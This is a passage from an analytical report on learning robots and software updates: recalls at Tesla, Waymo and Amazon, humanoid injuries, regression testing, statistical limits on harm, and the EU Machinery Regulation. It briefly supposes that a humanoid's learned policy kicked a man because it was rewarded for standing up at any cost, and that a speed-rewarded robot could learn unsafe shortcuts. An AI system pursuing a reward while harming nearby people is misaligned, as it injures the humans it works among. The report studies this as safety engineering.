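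Dydek and colleagues place more of the blame on the adaptive controller. In their simulation, the MH-96 could not recover after one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness, but a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe. A simulation cannot show that much, especially one that had to assume the size of the fault and did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. The NASA account is more convincing. The adaptive controller destroyed an aircraft that had already come out of its spin, but it did not cause the accident by itself.

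Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate in limit cycles near its maximum gain, but according to NASA (2015), they had considered this harmless in isolation. The aircraft had made 64 earlier flights, and pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains. But 64 flights without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate as high as 4.6% per flight, at 95% confidence.

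NASA still uses adaptive control in a more limited form. For its Space Launch System rocket, engineers kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part that strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 they tested this system on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

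### Updates from Tesla and Amazon

A maker's update can put the same fault into thousands of machines at once. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver-assistance system. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Tesla described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety. Tesla recalled 11,728 cars. It had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries.

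The cause is well established, because Tesla could reproduce the fault at will until it corrected the software, and not afterward. When a car woke from a low-power mode, the connection between two of its chips could fail. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly, and the car miscalculated the speed of nearby vehicles. Testing the networks on recorded video would probably have missed the fault, because nothing was wrong with the networks themselves.

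Tesla responded within hours. It cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it, restored older software on some cars and switched off collision warnings and automatic braking on others. It began sending out a corrected version on Monday. Drivers whose automatic braking was off lost a real safety function along with the false alarms.

Another Tesla problem came from an intended feature, so testing for bugs would not have caught it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that an update let cars pass through all-way stop junctions without stopping completely, under certain conditions. Tesla later recalled the software and planned to disable the feature from February 2022. A robot rewarded for speed could learn a similar shortcut without any engineer choosing it.

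Two Amazon delivery drones crashed four minutes apart on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, reports that each drone wrongly registered that it had landed and cut power to its six propellers, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, blamed the update. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces its finding for one of the crashes, that an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" led to a loss of engine power. The reason the altitude reading was wrong is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the drones' lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, more prone to errors in rain. But according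 to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report says there was no rain in the area that day.

Amazon also disputes the importance of a design change. The previous model had two metal switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground, and its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors (the two switches and the lidar) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the new model. A company spokesperson called it irresponsible to assume that they would have prevented the crashes. If the check worked as Bloomberg's sources described, though, a false lidar reading alone could not have cut the power. Amazon says it now combines several sensor inputs so that a single lidar error can't cause an accident.

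Testing on a closed range did its job here, because the drones failed where they could not hit anybody.

### Waymo's school buses

In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move the car off.

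Both pieces of software had a sensible purpose, but combining them created a danger. Testing the new prediction method alone could show that it was more accurate without revealing that danger.

The release was in wide use by mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Police issued 12 citations over the next two months. Waymo began rolling out a correction on 5 November and reached the last of its 3,067 cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident. Tesla took about two days to begin sending out its correction, partly because false braking comes with a warning chime and annoys the driver. A driverless car that moves off too soon has no driver to complain, and its passengers may mistake the error for ordinary driving.

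A trial on a small part of the fleet would probably have missed the problem too, because the 3,067 cars received only twelve citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, if Waymo had tried the release on 100 cars for four weeks, it could have expected about 0.2 citations and would have had roughly an 80% chance of seeing none. Counting every early departure, with or without a citation, would have made the trial more sensitive.

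The correction did not end the incidents. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including two from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025. The rate of incidents may still have fallen sharply, because the bad release had been in wide use for only about two months before that date and the period afterwards was longer. Either the correction was incomplete or something else can cause the same behaviour.

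Waymo has issued five other recalls since May 2025. They mostly concern weaknesses that its filings do not trace to a particular update:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, completed before the recall |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Restricted where and when they drove; final remedy still in development |
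| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update in June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving; final remedy still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, completed before the recall |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E-034 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026). The last two come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of these accounts describes an injury.

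The construction-zone problem also came back after a correction. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too high a priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times, according to Rivers.

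None of this shows that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, and Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. But a maker can greatly improve average safety and still need several attempts to remove one dangerous behaviour. In the meantime, the restrictions on freeways and flood-prone roads were more dependable because they did not depend on the engineers finding the right cause. The owner of the warehouse fleet could similarly keep robots out of an aisle where they behave badly until the maker shows that an update has fixed the problem.

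### A humanoid that kicked a man in the nose

In February 2026, a video circulated of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man, apparently its operator, tried to catch it. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and kicked him in the nose, which bled heavily. Eren Chen, who posted the footage, said reinforcement learning had trained the robot to do "whatever it takes" to stand up after a fall (Landymore, *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*).

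If so, the policy would have been rewarded for standing up but not penalized for hitting people, so it would not have learned to keep its legs still when someone was leaning over it. But Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company, and his post does not include the G1's training objective or a log of what its software was doing. Landymore adds that G1s often thrash when they fall, though not always. That fits Chen's explanation, but it would also fit a balance policy that kept sending commands after the robot had fallen into positions absent from its training. Someone may also have triggered the recovery movement by remote control.

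The training explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, an investigator would need to know which policy was active when the robot kicked and what its reward contained. The investigator could then run the same policy in simulation, with a dummy beside the fallen robot, to see whether it kicks regardless of what is nearby.

There is no sign that the robot was learning at the time, so a ban on learning after sale would probably not have prevented the injury. A simpler safeguard that might have prevented it is to make a humanoid's motors go limp once it is on the ground, until everyone has moved away. Cutting the power while it is still standing is dangerous. The safeguard would help whichever explanation is right, but it would not protect somebody underneath the robot as it falls.

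### Injuries where learning probably made no difference

In two other cases, a robot hit a child while performing a routine. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* describes a humanoid dancing in a shopping mall in March 2026 that failed to detect a child and struck the child's face with its arm. According to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration at a museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator. Reports of this case date from August 2026.

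These robots may well have used learned policies to keep their balance, but a machine replaying recorded movements would also have hit a child standing that close. In both cases, the obvious precaution was to keep the audience out of reach or to stop the routine when somebody came near.

Both accounts come from the OECD's incident monitor, which uses a computer program to write summaries from news reports. These summaries are useful for finding cases but are poor evidence of causes. For example, OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025) attributes the drone crashes to an "AI malfunction" and repeats the explanation about rain, but the NTSB's finding mentions neither.

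Even the number of injured children is uncertain. In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, Nisevic and Ge (2026) discuss a video from early June 2026 of a humanoid kicking a child during a martial arts performance. They write that the child was not seriously hurt. This could be a different incident from the one in Xiangyang. If it is the same one, either they or the OECD summary is badly wrong about the injury.

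Conventional industrial robots can also have dangerous software faults. In March 2025, Universal Robots' *Software improvement to improve detection of mechanical damage* (2025) warned customers about two robot arms, the UR20 and UR30. When the safety system flagged a possible internal fault under extreme conditions, it could stop the arm hard enough to damage a joint. Repeated stops could eventually make the joint fail, which could seriously injure or kill someone within reach. The company found the problem in its own testing and knew of no actual failures. It issued an update that stops the arm less harshly and detects joints about to fail.

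On these arms, some stops added to the damage. This matters for learning robots because shields rely on stopping, and their designers normally treat a stop as safe however often it happens. A robot that explores may trigger protective stops far more often than one that repeats a fixed task, so its maker should test the stopping mechanism at that higher rate.

Other humanoid failures damaged only equipment. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* describes a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory and brought the crane down, narrowly missing technicians. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* covers robots that ran into barriers or broke at the waist in 2026. Neither summary gives enough technical detail to tell whether a learned policy was responsible.

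### Has a robot's own learning injured anyone?

None of the injuries described here has been traced to a robot that was learning in the field. The closest case is the X-15, whose controller only adjusted gains by a fixed rule. But these are well-publicised accidents, and they can't establish that no such injury has happened. At least three possible reasons could explain why none appears among them.

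Safeguards probably prevented some accidents. The fleet experiments kept operators nearby and confined the robots' work mostly to tabletops, and Google's legged robot had a recovery controller. But nobody has tested these measures among the untrained public for long enough to measure an injury rate.

A more likely reason is that few robots have learned near people for long. The 16-robot and 96-robot experiments together include only about 720 robot-hours of live learning, too few to detect an injury rate unless it was very high. About 16,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, according to Nisevic and Ge, but they do not necessarily learn after installation.

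Weak reporting could also hide cases. The United States has a comparatively good reporting system for driverless cars. NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026) records an investigation prompted by a crash report to the regulator after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school. For the humanoids above, the public evidence is mostly video and second-hand summaries, so accidents at shows, where people are filming, are more likely to become public than accidents in a factory or warehouse.

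Public registers only partly fill the gap. The Machine Record, a register of incidents with commercial robots, has an entry on the school-bus inquiry, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, that links to three news articles but not to the regulator's own document. The OECD monitor also counts events that are not comparable. Its entry *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* classes a former engineer's allegations as an incident, although no injury had occurred. Adding up such entries would not give a meaningful injury rate.

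Minor events are easy to miss even in a regulated industry. In November 2025, an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable as it left a customer's garden in Texas. Amazon reported the event and the aviation regulator looked into it, but FLYING reports that the NTSB did not investigate because the event fell below its threshold. It is reasonable for investigators to spend their time elsewhere, but near misses are the best warning a maker gets before someone is hurt.

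Even a well-reported injury might not be traceable to learning. Waymo could link the school-bus problem to one release because it knew which software every car was running. If each warehouse robot adjusted its own weights, a thousand robots could be running a thousand different policies, and the one that hit somebody might have changed again before an investigator arrived. The accident would probably just be reported as a malfunction. To find out more, the investigator would need the robot's exact weights and any stored memory from the moment of the accident, and a record of what it had recently learned.

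## How can an updated policy be shown to be no more dangerous than the old one?

Investigators may be unable to trace an accident to something a robot learned, so makers need to catch dangerous updates before they injure anyone. Makers usually check that an update improves the robot's work, but an updated policy can pass that check and still contain a *regression*, something it gets wrong that the old version got right.

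### How success can rise while safety falls

Training a policy on new tasks changes the weights that encode its old behavior, so it can forget anything the new data don't cover. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on physical robot arms, scoring each task from 0 to 100. Policies trained separately on five single-arm tasks averaged 86.9, while a policy trained on the same tasks one after another averaged 31.4 at the end. It scored 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second, so testing only the newest task would have missed the forgetting.

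Robots can forget cautious habits too. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), agents trained with constrained policy optimisation forgot more than agents trained with a method that protects old skills. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods on simulated running robots that had to keep to a speed limit as they lost and regained legs, and on a simulated arm that had to work without tipping over a coffee mug. The methods generally failed to both keep to the safety limits and retain what they had learned under earlier conditions. The researchers told the algorithms whenever conditions changed, so the task would be harder for a real robot without that information.

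Robot training can also damage the general knowledge that a VLA starts with. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that, after training on robot data alone, one vision-language model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in a picture. Guessing should score about half, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. It may still have been able to recognise objects, but nobody could rely on it to list hazards for a semantic shield.

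An update can also make a robot better at harmful tasks if nothing in its training discourages them. *HazardArena* (2026) tested this on a Franka arm with pairs of similar instructions, one safe and one hazardous, in categories such as mixing cleaning products and inserting something into an electrical outlet. After training on only the safe instructions, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut hazardous completions to 0.4% without reducing success on the safe tasks, but this method requires someone to anticipate the hazards.

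Finally, in a learning fleet like that of Wang and colleagues, each policy affects the data that the next one learns from. If the warehouse robots started driving faster, workers might avoid their aisles. The near-miss count would then fall, but the next policy would train mostly on recordings of empty aisles and be badly prepared for a worker who did step out.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar distortion in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves. If the records leave out human interventions, a task that a person rescued looks like one the policy completed safely alone.

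### Replaying old lessons and old failures

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep mixing old data into training. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the average score on the five tasks rose to 97.2, and storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent any average loss on earlier tasks. The policy also had to train on the old data often enough. When only 5% of training batches came from the stored data, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average.

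A small random sample may include too few of the rare cases that matter for safety. If one in 1,000 of the warehouse's recordings shows somebody on a ladder, a 2% sample of 100,000 recordings will contain about two such recordings. This is another reason to keep rare, dangerous cases permanently.

Another option is to change less of the policy. In simulation, Korniak and colleagues compared retraining a whole VLA with retraining only the part that generates movements. Retraining everything improved results on familiar objects by at least 12 percentage points, but it lowered results on unfamiliar ones by 10.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for the smaller change.

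*SafeAdapt* (2026) calculates a region of weights within which the policy provably stays safe on its old task, then keeps all further training inside that region. It was the only method tested that preserved perfect safety on the old task. But the tests used small grid-world games, and the trade-off between staying safe and learning the new task seemed to worsen as the games got larger. The method is still far from providing a proof for a VLA with billions of weights.

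Engineers still have to test the updated policy. Zhou and colleagues describe rerunning failed cases to see whether the update fixed them, and successful cases to see whether it broke anything. For the warehouse, engineers could first screen the policy in a simulator or world model, then restage every recorded collision and near miss with a dummy. Playing back the old video isn't enough, because once the new policy moves the robot differently, the video no longer shows what the robot would see.

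One replay per case isn't enough either. A policy that hits the dummy in one attempt out of five will pass a single replay 80% of the time, but will pass all of ten replays only 11% of the time. If engineers keep adjusting the policy until it passes the same cases, passing them is weak evidence that it will pass others. They should hold some cases back for a final test and replace them once the results have influenced an update.

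### Estimating harm from old records

Replays cover only known failures. A maker can estimate how often a new policy would cause harm in ordinary work by reweighting the old policy's records, as Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu does. In the earlier warehouse example, reweighting gave an estimated near-miss rate of 2.5% for a candidate that would pass people quickly half the time, compared with 1.3% for the old policy.

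An estimate of a policy's performance can be badly wrong, so it needs a confidence limit. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed one in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) and used it in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) to decide whether to accept an update. The user chooses a minimum performance and a probability $\delta$, the highest acceptable chance of approving a policy that falls below that minimum. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

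The separate test data matter because each bad candidate can pass by luck with probability up to $\delta$. Testing two candidates on the same data could double the chance of approving a bad one.

The same mathematics can limit harm from above. Let $X_i$ be zero if encounter $i$ had no near miss, and the encounter's weight if it did. If no weight exceeds $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's near-miss rate is at most

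$$\bar{X} + s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average of the $X_i$, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of encounters. In the warehouse example, each quick pass has a weight of 5, so $c$ is 5. At 95% confidence, and if the records match the true rates, the upper limit is 9.6% after 1,000 encounters, 3.8% after 10,000 and 2.8% after 100,000. If each of the 1,000 robots meets one person an hour, collecting 100,000 encounters takes about six days.

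These limits are cautious. In a simulation by Thomas and colleagues, their formula was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time but made no errors in 100,000 trials. A tighter limit they tested, based on resampling the data, was wrong about 5% of the time but has no strict guarantee. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reduces the data needed much further by adding a learned model of the environment, but its limits are also approximate.

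These methods are hard to use on current robots because the weights depend on how likely each policy was to choose each action, and many VLAs generate movements without giving an explicit probability. The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't change. Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simple control problems and digital marketing data, not on robots.

The guarantee also weakens as updates accumulate. The original paper limited the chance of approving a bad policy to $2\delta$ over any number of updates, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ updates. With weekly updates and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit after a year is 2.6, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the chance below 5% for the year, the maker would need a $\delta$ of about 0.001 each week, which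 roughly doubles the data required.

### Comparing two policies in real trials

Engineers eventually have to run the new policy on real robots. They often run a few trials of each policy, check the results and add more trials if the answer is unclear. This makes a false positive more likely, because an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single check. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower when engineers repeatedly check a growing set of trials, because the checks share data, but it is still above 5%.

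*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets engineers check the results after every trial. The engineers choose a maximum number of trials and a total error rate in advance, and STEP spreads this error rate over the trials. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy and an error rate of 5%, each trial can add 0.1 percentage points to the total. Before the trials start, a computer works out which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each point. After each pair of trials, the engineers can then declare one policy better or continue.

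With a towel-folding robot, STEP distinguished a policy with a 56% success rate from one with a 92% success rate after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. It did not distinguish two vision-language-action models with success rates of 68% and 76% in 100 trials each. An undecided result like this doesn't show that two policies are equally good or, in a safety comparison, equally safe.

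Requiring proof that the new policy is better would avoid this mistake. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a common rule: keep the current policy unless the lower limit on a candidate's performance is above the current policy's performance. But a candidate exactly as safe as the current policy would almost always fail this test. To show that a policy is "no more dangerous", a maker therefore has to state how much extra harm it would tolerate and collect enough data to rule out anything worse.

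Comparing the two policies' rates of near misses is practical. A standard test needs about 1,600 encounters per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 1.3% and one of 2.5%. Comparing rates of rare collisions is much harder. Distinguishing one collision per million robot-hours from two per million would take about 18.5 million hours on each policy, which is more than three years of the entire fleet's work per policy.

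### Fifty robots for a day

A staged release limits the damage while the maker collects this evidence. If only fifty robots received the faulty update imagined earlier, which caused one collision per 1,000 robot-hours, they would have an average of 0.8 collisions a day, compared with 16 for the whole fleet. But there is a 45% chance that the fifty would have no collisions on a given day, which would make the update look safe.

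The *rule of three* tells engineers how much they can conclude from a period without a harmful event. If events occur independently at a rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-rn}$. This equals 5% when $rn$ is about 3, so at 95% confidence

$$r \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Fifty robots working for one day give 800 robot-hours. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the true event rate could still be as high as 3/800, or 0.00375 per hour. That rate would mean 60 events a day across the whole fleet.

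| Operation of one version without a harmful event | Robot-hours | Upper limit per million hours | Events per day in the whole fleet at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robots for 1 day | 800 | 3,750 | 60 |
| 200 robots for 3 days | 9,600 | 313 | 5 |
| 1,000 robots for 1 week | 112,000 | 27 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 robots for 188 days | 3 million | 1 | 0.016 |

If a fleet gets a new version every week, each version's own record is therefore too short to show a rate below about 27 per million hours. Showing a rate below one per million hours takes about six months without an update.

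Even then, a policy whose true rate is one event per million hours would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without an event. A policy with a true rate of one per 10 million hours would have a 74% chance. If one event did occur, the fleet would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* explains that testing becomes very expensive and then infeasible as the target failure probability gets smaller.

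The rule of three also assumes that the hours are independent and representative. Fifty robots on the same dry floor on the same quiet day don't provide 800 independent hours, so makers should spread the trial over different sites, shifts and loads. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops cautious limits for tests that may depend on one another.

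A short trial can still detect a rise in near misses. In 800 hours, with one encounter an hour, the old near-miss rate of 1.3% would produce about 10 near misses, and a rate of 2.5% would produce 20. If the maker stops the trial at the 17th near miss, it will wrongly stop a policy with the old rate about 4% of the time and correctly stop one with the higher rate about 78% of the time. However, the new policy might have fewer but more serious near misses, so the maker should also record the speed and distance for each one.

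### Monitoring and going back

After the release, the maker has to monitor both the actions the new policy proposes and the actions the robot carries out, because a shield can hide a worse policy by correcting it more often. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend logging both.

The update can also make monitoring less accurate. Many failure detectors use the policy's internal signals, which change when the policy does, so engineers have to recalibrate the detectors. If they raise an alarm threshold because the new policy sets it off too often, they could hide the problem the alarm is meant to detect.

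If something goes wrong, the quickest remedy is usually a *rollback* to the previous version, as Tesla did on some of its cars. The maker should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as a single collision or a set number of near misses. The rollback should also restore the sensor processing and shield settings that engineers tested with the previous policy.

Rolling back to the old policy can't repair a mechanical fault or reverse a change in friction, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If the warehouse robots' wheels have worn since the old policy last ran, its braking distances may no longer be safe. Workers may also have got used to how the robots give way under the new policy, and could misjudge them under the old one. Slowing every robot before restoring the old policy would give people time to adjust.

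### How much of the old version's record counts?

According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the safety standard IEC 61508 allows past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, six months of operation without a harmful event would no longer count as evidence after an update. Salako and colleagues argue that this wastes relevant evidence, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But a retrained policy may have billions of changed weights, and a small average change in them doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

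Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can conclude about a replacement that is probably better. They use $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities that the old and new systems fail when they have to act. For a warehouse robot, each encounter with a person could count as one such occasion. The assessor states a confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse:

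$$\Pr(p_B \le p_A) = c$$

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, most of which the assessor would have to guess. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then considers every distribution consistent with those beliefs and the test results, and uses the most pessimistic answer.

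Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 encounters and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Without any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

$$1 - (1 - p_A)\,c = 1 - 0.999 \times 0.9 \approx 0.10$$

That is about a hundred times worse than the old system, because in the other 10% the system could fail every time.

A moderate amount of testing rules out such extreme cases. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, then 1,000 encounters without a failure bring the new system's worst-case expected probability of failure down to 0.00104. But further testing cannot bring it below 0.001. The assessor's stated beliefs allow both systems to have a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and no finite test can completely rule this out.

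To get a lower figure, the assessor has to know more about the old system. Littlewood and colleagues also calculated results for an assessor with a full distribution for the old system, averaging about one failure in 1,000:

| Encounters without a failure | Worst case with 90% confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst case with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.00054 |
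| 10,000 | 0.00026 | 0.00016 |
| 100,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00004 |

The old record therefore helps much more when the assessor is nearly certain that the update did no harm. In one comparison, 90% confidence required 100,000 failure-free runs to support a claim for which the classical formula needs about 40,000. With complete confidence, 100,000 runs supported a stronger claim that would classically need 175,000. (The two methods calculate slightly different things: the classical one gives a 99% upper limit, and the conservative one an expected value.)

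They also show that even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse would be too optimistic to start from the old system's distribution and update it with the new test results, though this may seem cautious. For an old system much like the one in the table, this shortcut would give an expected failure probability of 0.000083 after 10,000 failure-free encounters, but the worst case is 0.000138. The shortcut assumes that the new system can be much better where the old one was already good, which doesn't follow from knowing that it is no worse.

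*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to the chance that software will run without failure.

### Where could the confidence come from?

The argument depends on $c$, and Salako and colleagues describe several ways to justify it. The most convincing case is adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new system should fail only where the old one would have, unless the monitor introduces a fault of its own. A bug fix gives weaker support because fixes sometimes create new bugs, so the assessor should consider how often that has happened in similar projects.

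A retrained policy fits neither case well. The maker could instead base $c$ on its own history. If 3 of its last 50 updates turned out to be more dangerous than the policies they replaced, a $c$ above 0.94 would be hard to defend. Even 0.94 would be too high if the maker had missed any dangerous updates, which could easily happen with weekly releases.

The calculation also assumes that the robot's surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused a navigation component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that conditions in the new rocket would be no more demanding. A warehouse policy can change the robots' surroundings, because people respond to how the robots drive.

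A better approach for the warehouse may be to keep the shield fixed and measure how often each new policy triggers it. Suppose the shield fails to prevent a collision in one out of 10,000 activations. If the old policy triggers the shield once per 100 robot-hours, collisions occur once per million hours. A new policy that triggers it once every 10 hours would have ten collisions per million hours. The maker would easily detect the increase in the 800-hour trial, because there would be about 80 activations instead of 8.

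The maker would still have to measure the shield's failure rate, but it could do this with dummies before the robots go near anyone. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 activations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the shield fails less than once in 10,000 activations. Ten test robots, each staging one activation a minute, could complete them in 50 hours. The result would apply to later policies as long as the shield and the robot's brakes stayed the same and the new policies didn't put the shield in harder situations. A policy that approaches blind corners faster would make the shield's job harder, so the dummy tests have to cover the speeds and distances at which the new policy triggers the shield.

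## What do current rules ask of a machine that changes after sale?

From January 2027, European law will require an independent assessor to examine a safety function that changes through learning, but probably not a task policy that learns. Makers will then have another reason to keep the shield fixed while the task policy learns.

The European Union has unusually detailed rules on machines that change after sale, although most of them don't apply yet:

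| EU law | What it means for a learning robot | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Determines who pays if the robot injures someone | To products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Sets safety requirements and determines who checks them | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Cover some robots, but no longer machinery as such | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
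| AI requirements for machinery | Still to be written | The European Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2028 |

Until 20 January 2027, makers follow the Machinery Directive of 2006, which doesn't mention learning.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires makers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it. The assessment must cover hazards that could arise later in the machine's life, if the maker can foresee them as an intended result of its "self-evolving behaviour". If the maker of the warehouse robots wants them to learn to pass people faster, it must assess the fastest passing they might learn as well as the cautious driving they ship with. The duty doesn't cover unforeseeable changes, which may be the more dangerous ones in a policy with billions of weights.

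The regulation also sets requirements for control systems:

- The maker fixes the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe.
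- If a wireless connection fails, this must not create a hazard.

Read literally, the rule on learning is close to the strictest definition of safe exploration, which allows no violations at any step. The rule includes no violation budget and no permitted probability of violation. A task policy alone could hardly meet it, because a change such as driving at 1.3 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s could always lead to a hazardous situation. If a fixed shield keeps enough distance at either speed, the maker can argue much more convincingly that the change is harmless.

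The same rule limits what the shield itself may learn. A robot that measures its own braking could safely increase its separation distance as its wheels wear. Reducing the distance after somebody fits new wheels would be harder to justify, because one wrong measurement could leave too little room to stop. Elnagdi's proposal to have a second learning agent adjust a shield's sensitivity would have the same problem.

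If the state of the art makes one of the regulation's requirements impossible to meet in full, the maker must come as close as it can. This probably leaves some room for robots to learn near people, but it does not give makers general permission to experiment on them.

Makers must also enable a self-evolving machine to record how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and those data must be kept for a year. Logs of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. After an accident, investigators could therefore learn a good deal about the shield but might find no copy of the task policy that led the robot into trouble. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but that evidence may not include a copy of the changed weights.

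### When does a change count as a new machine?

Under the Machinery Regulation, a professional who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the maker's legal duties and has to assess the machine again. A physical or digital change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine goes on sale or into use.
2. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
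4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a logistics company retrains its robots to drive faster and then needs to connect an extra laser scanner to their safety controllers. If the maker hadn't planned for this, the company would probably become the legal manufacturer of the modified robots. The same could happen if its workers taught a robot to carry tall loads that made it likely to tip over.

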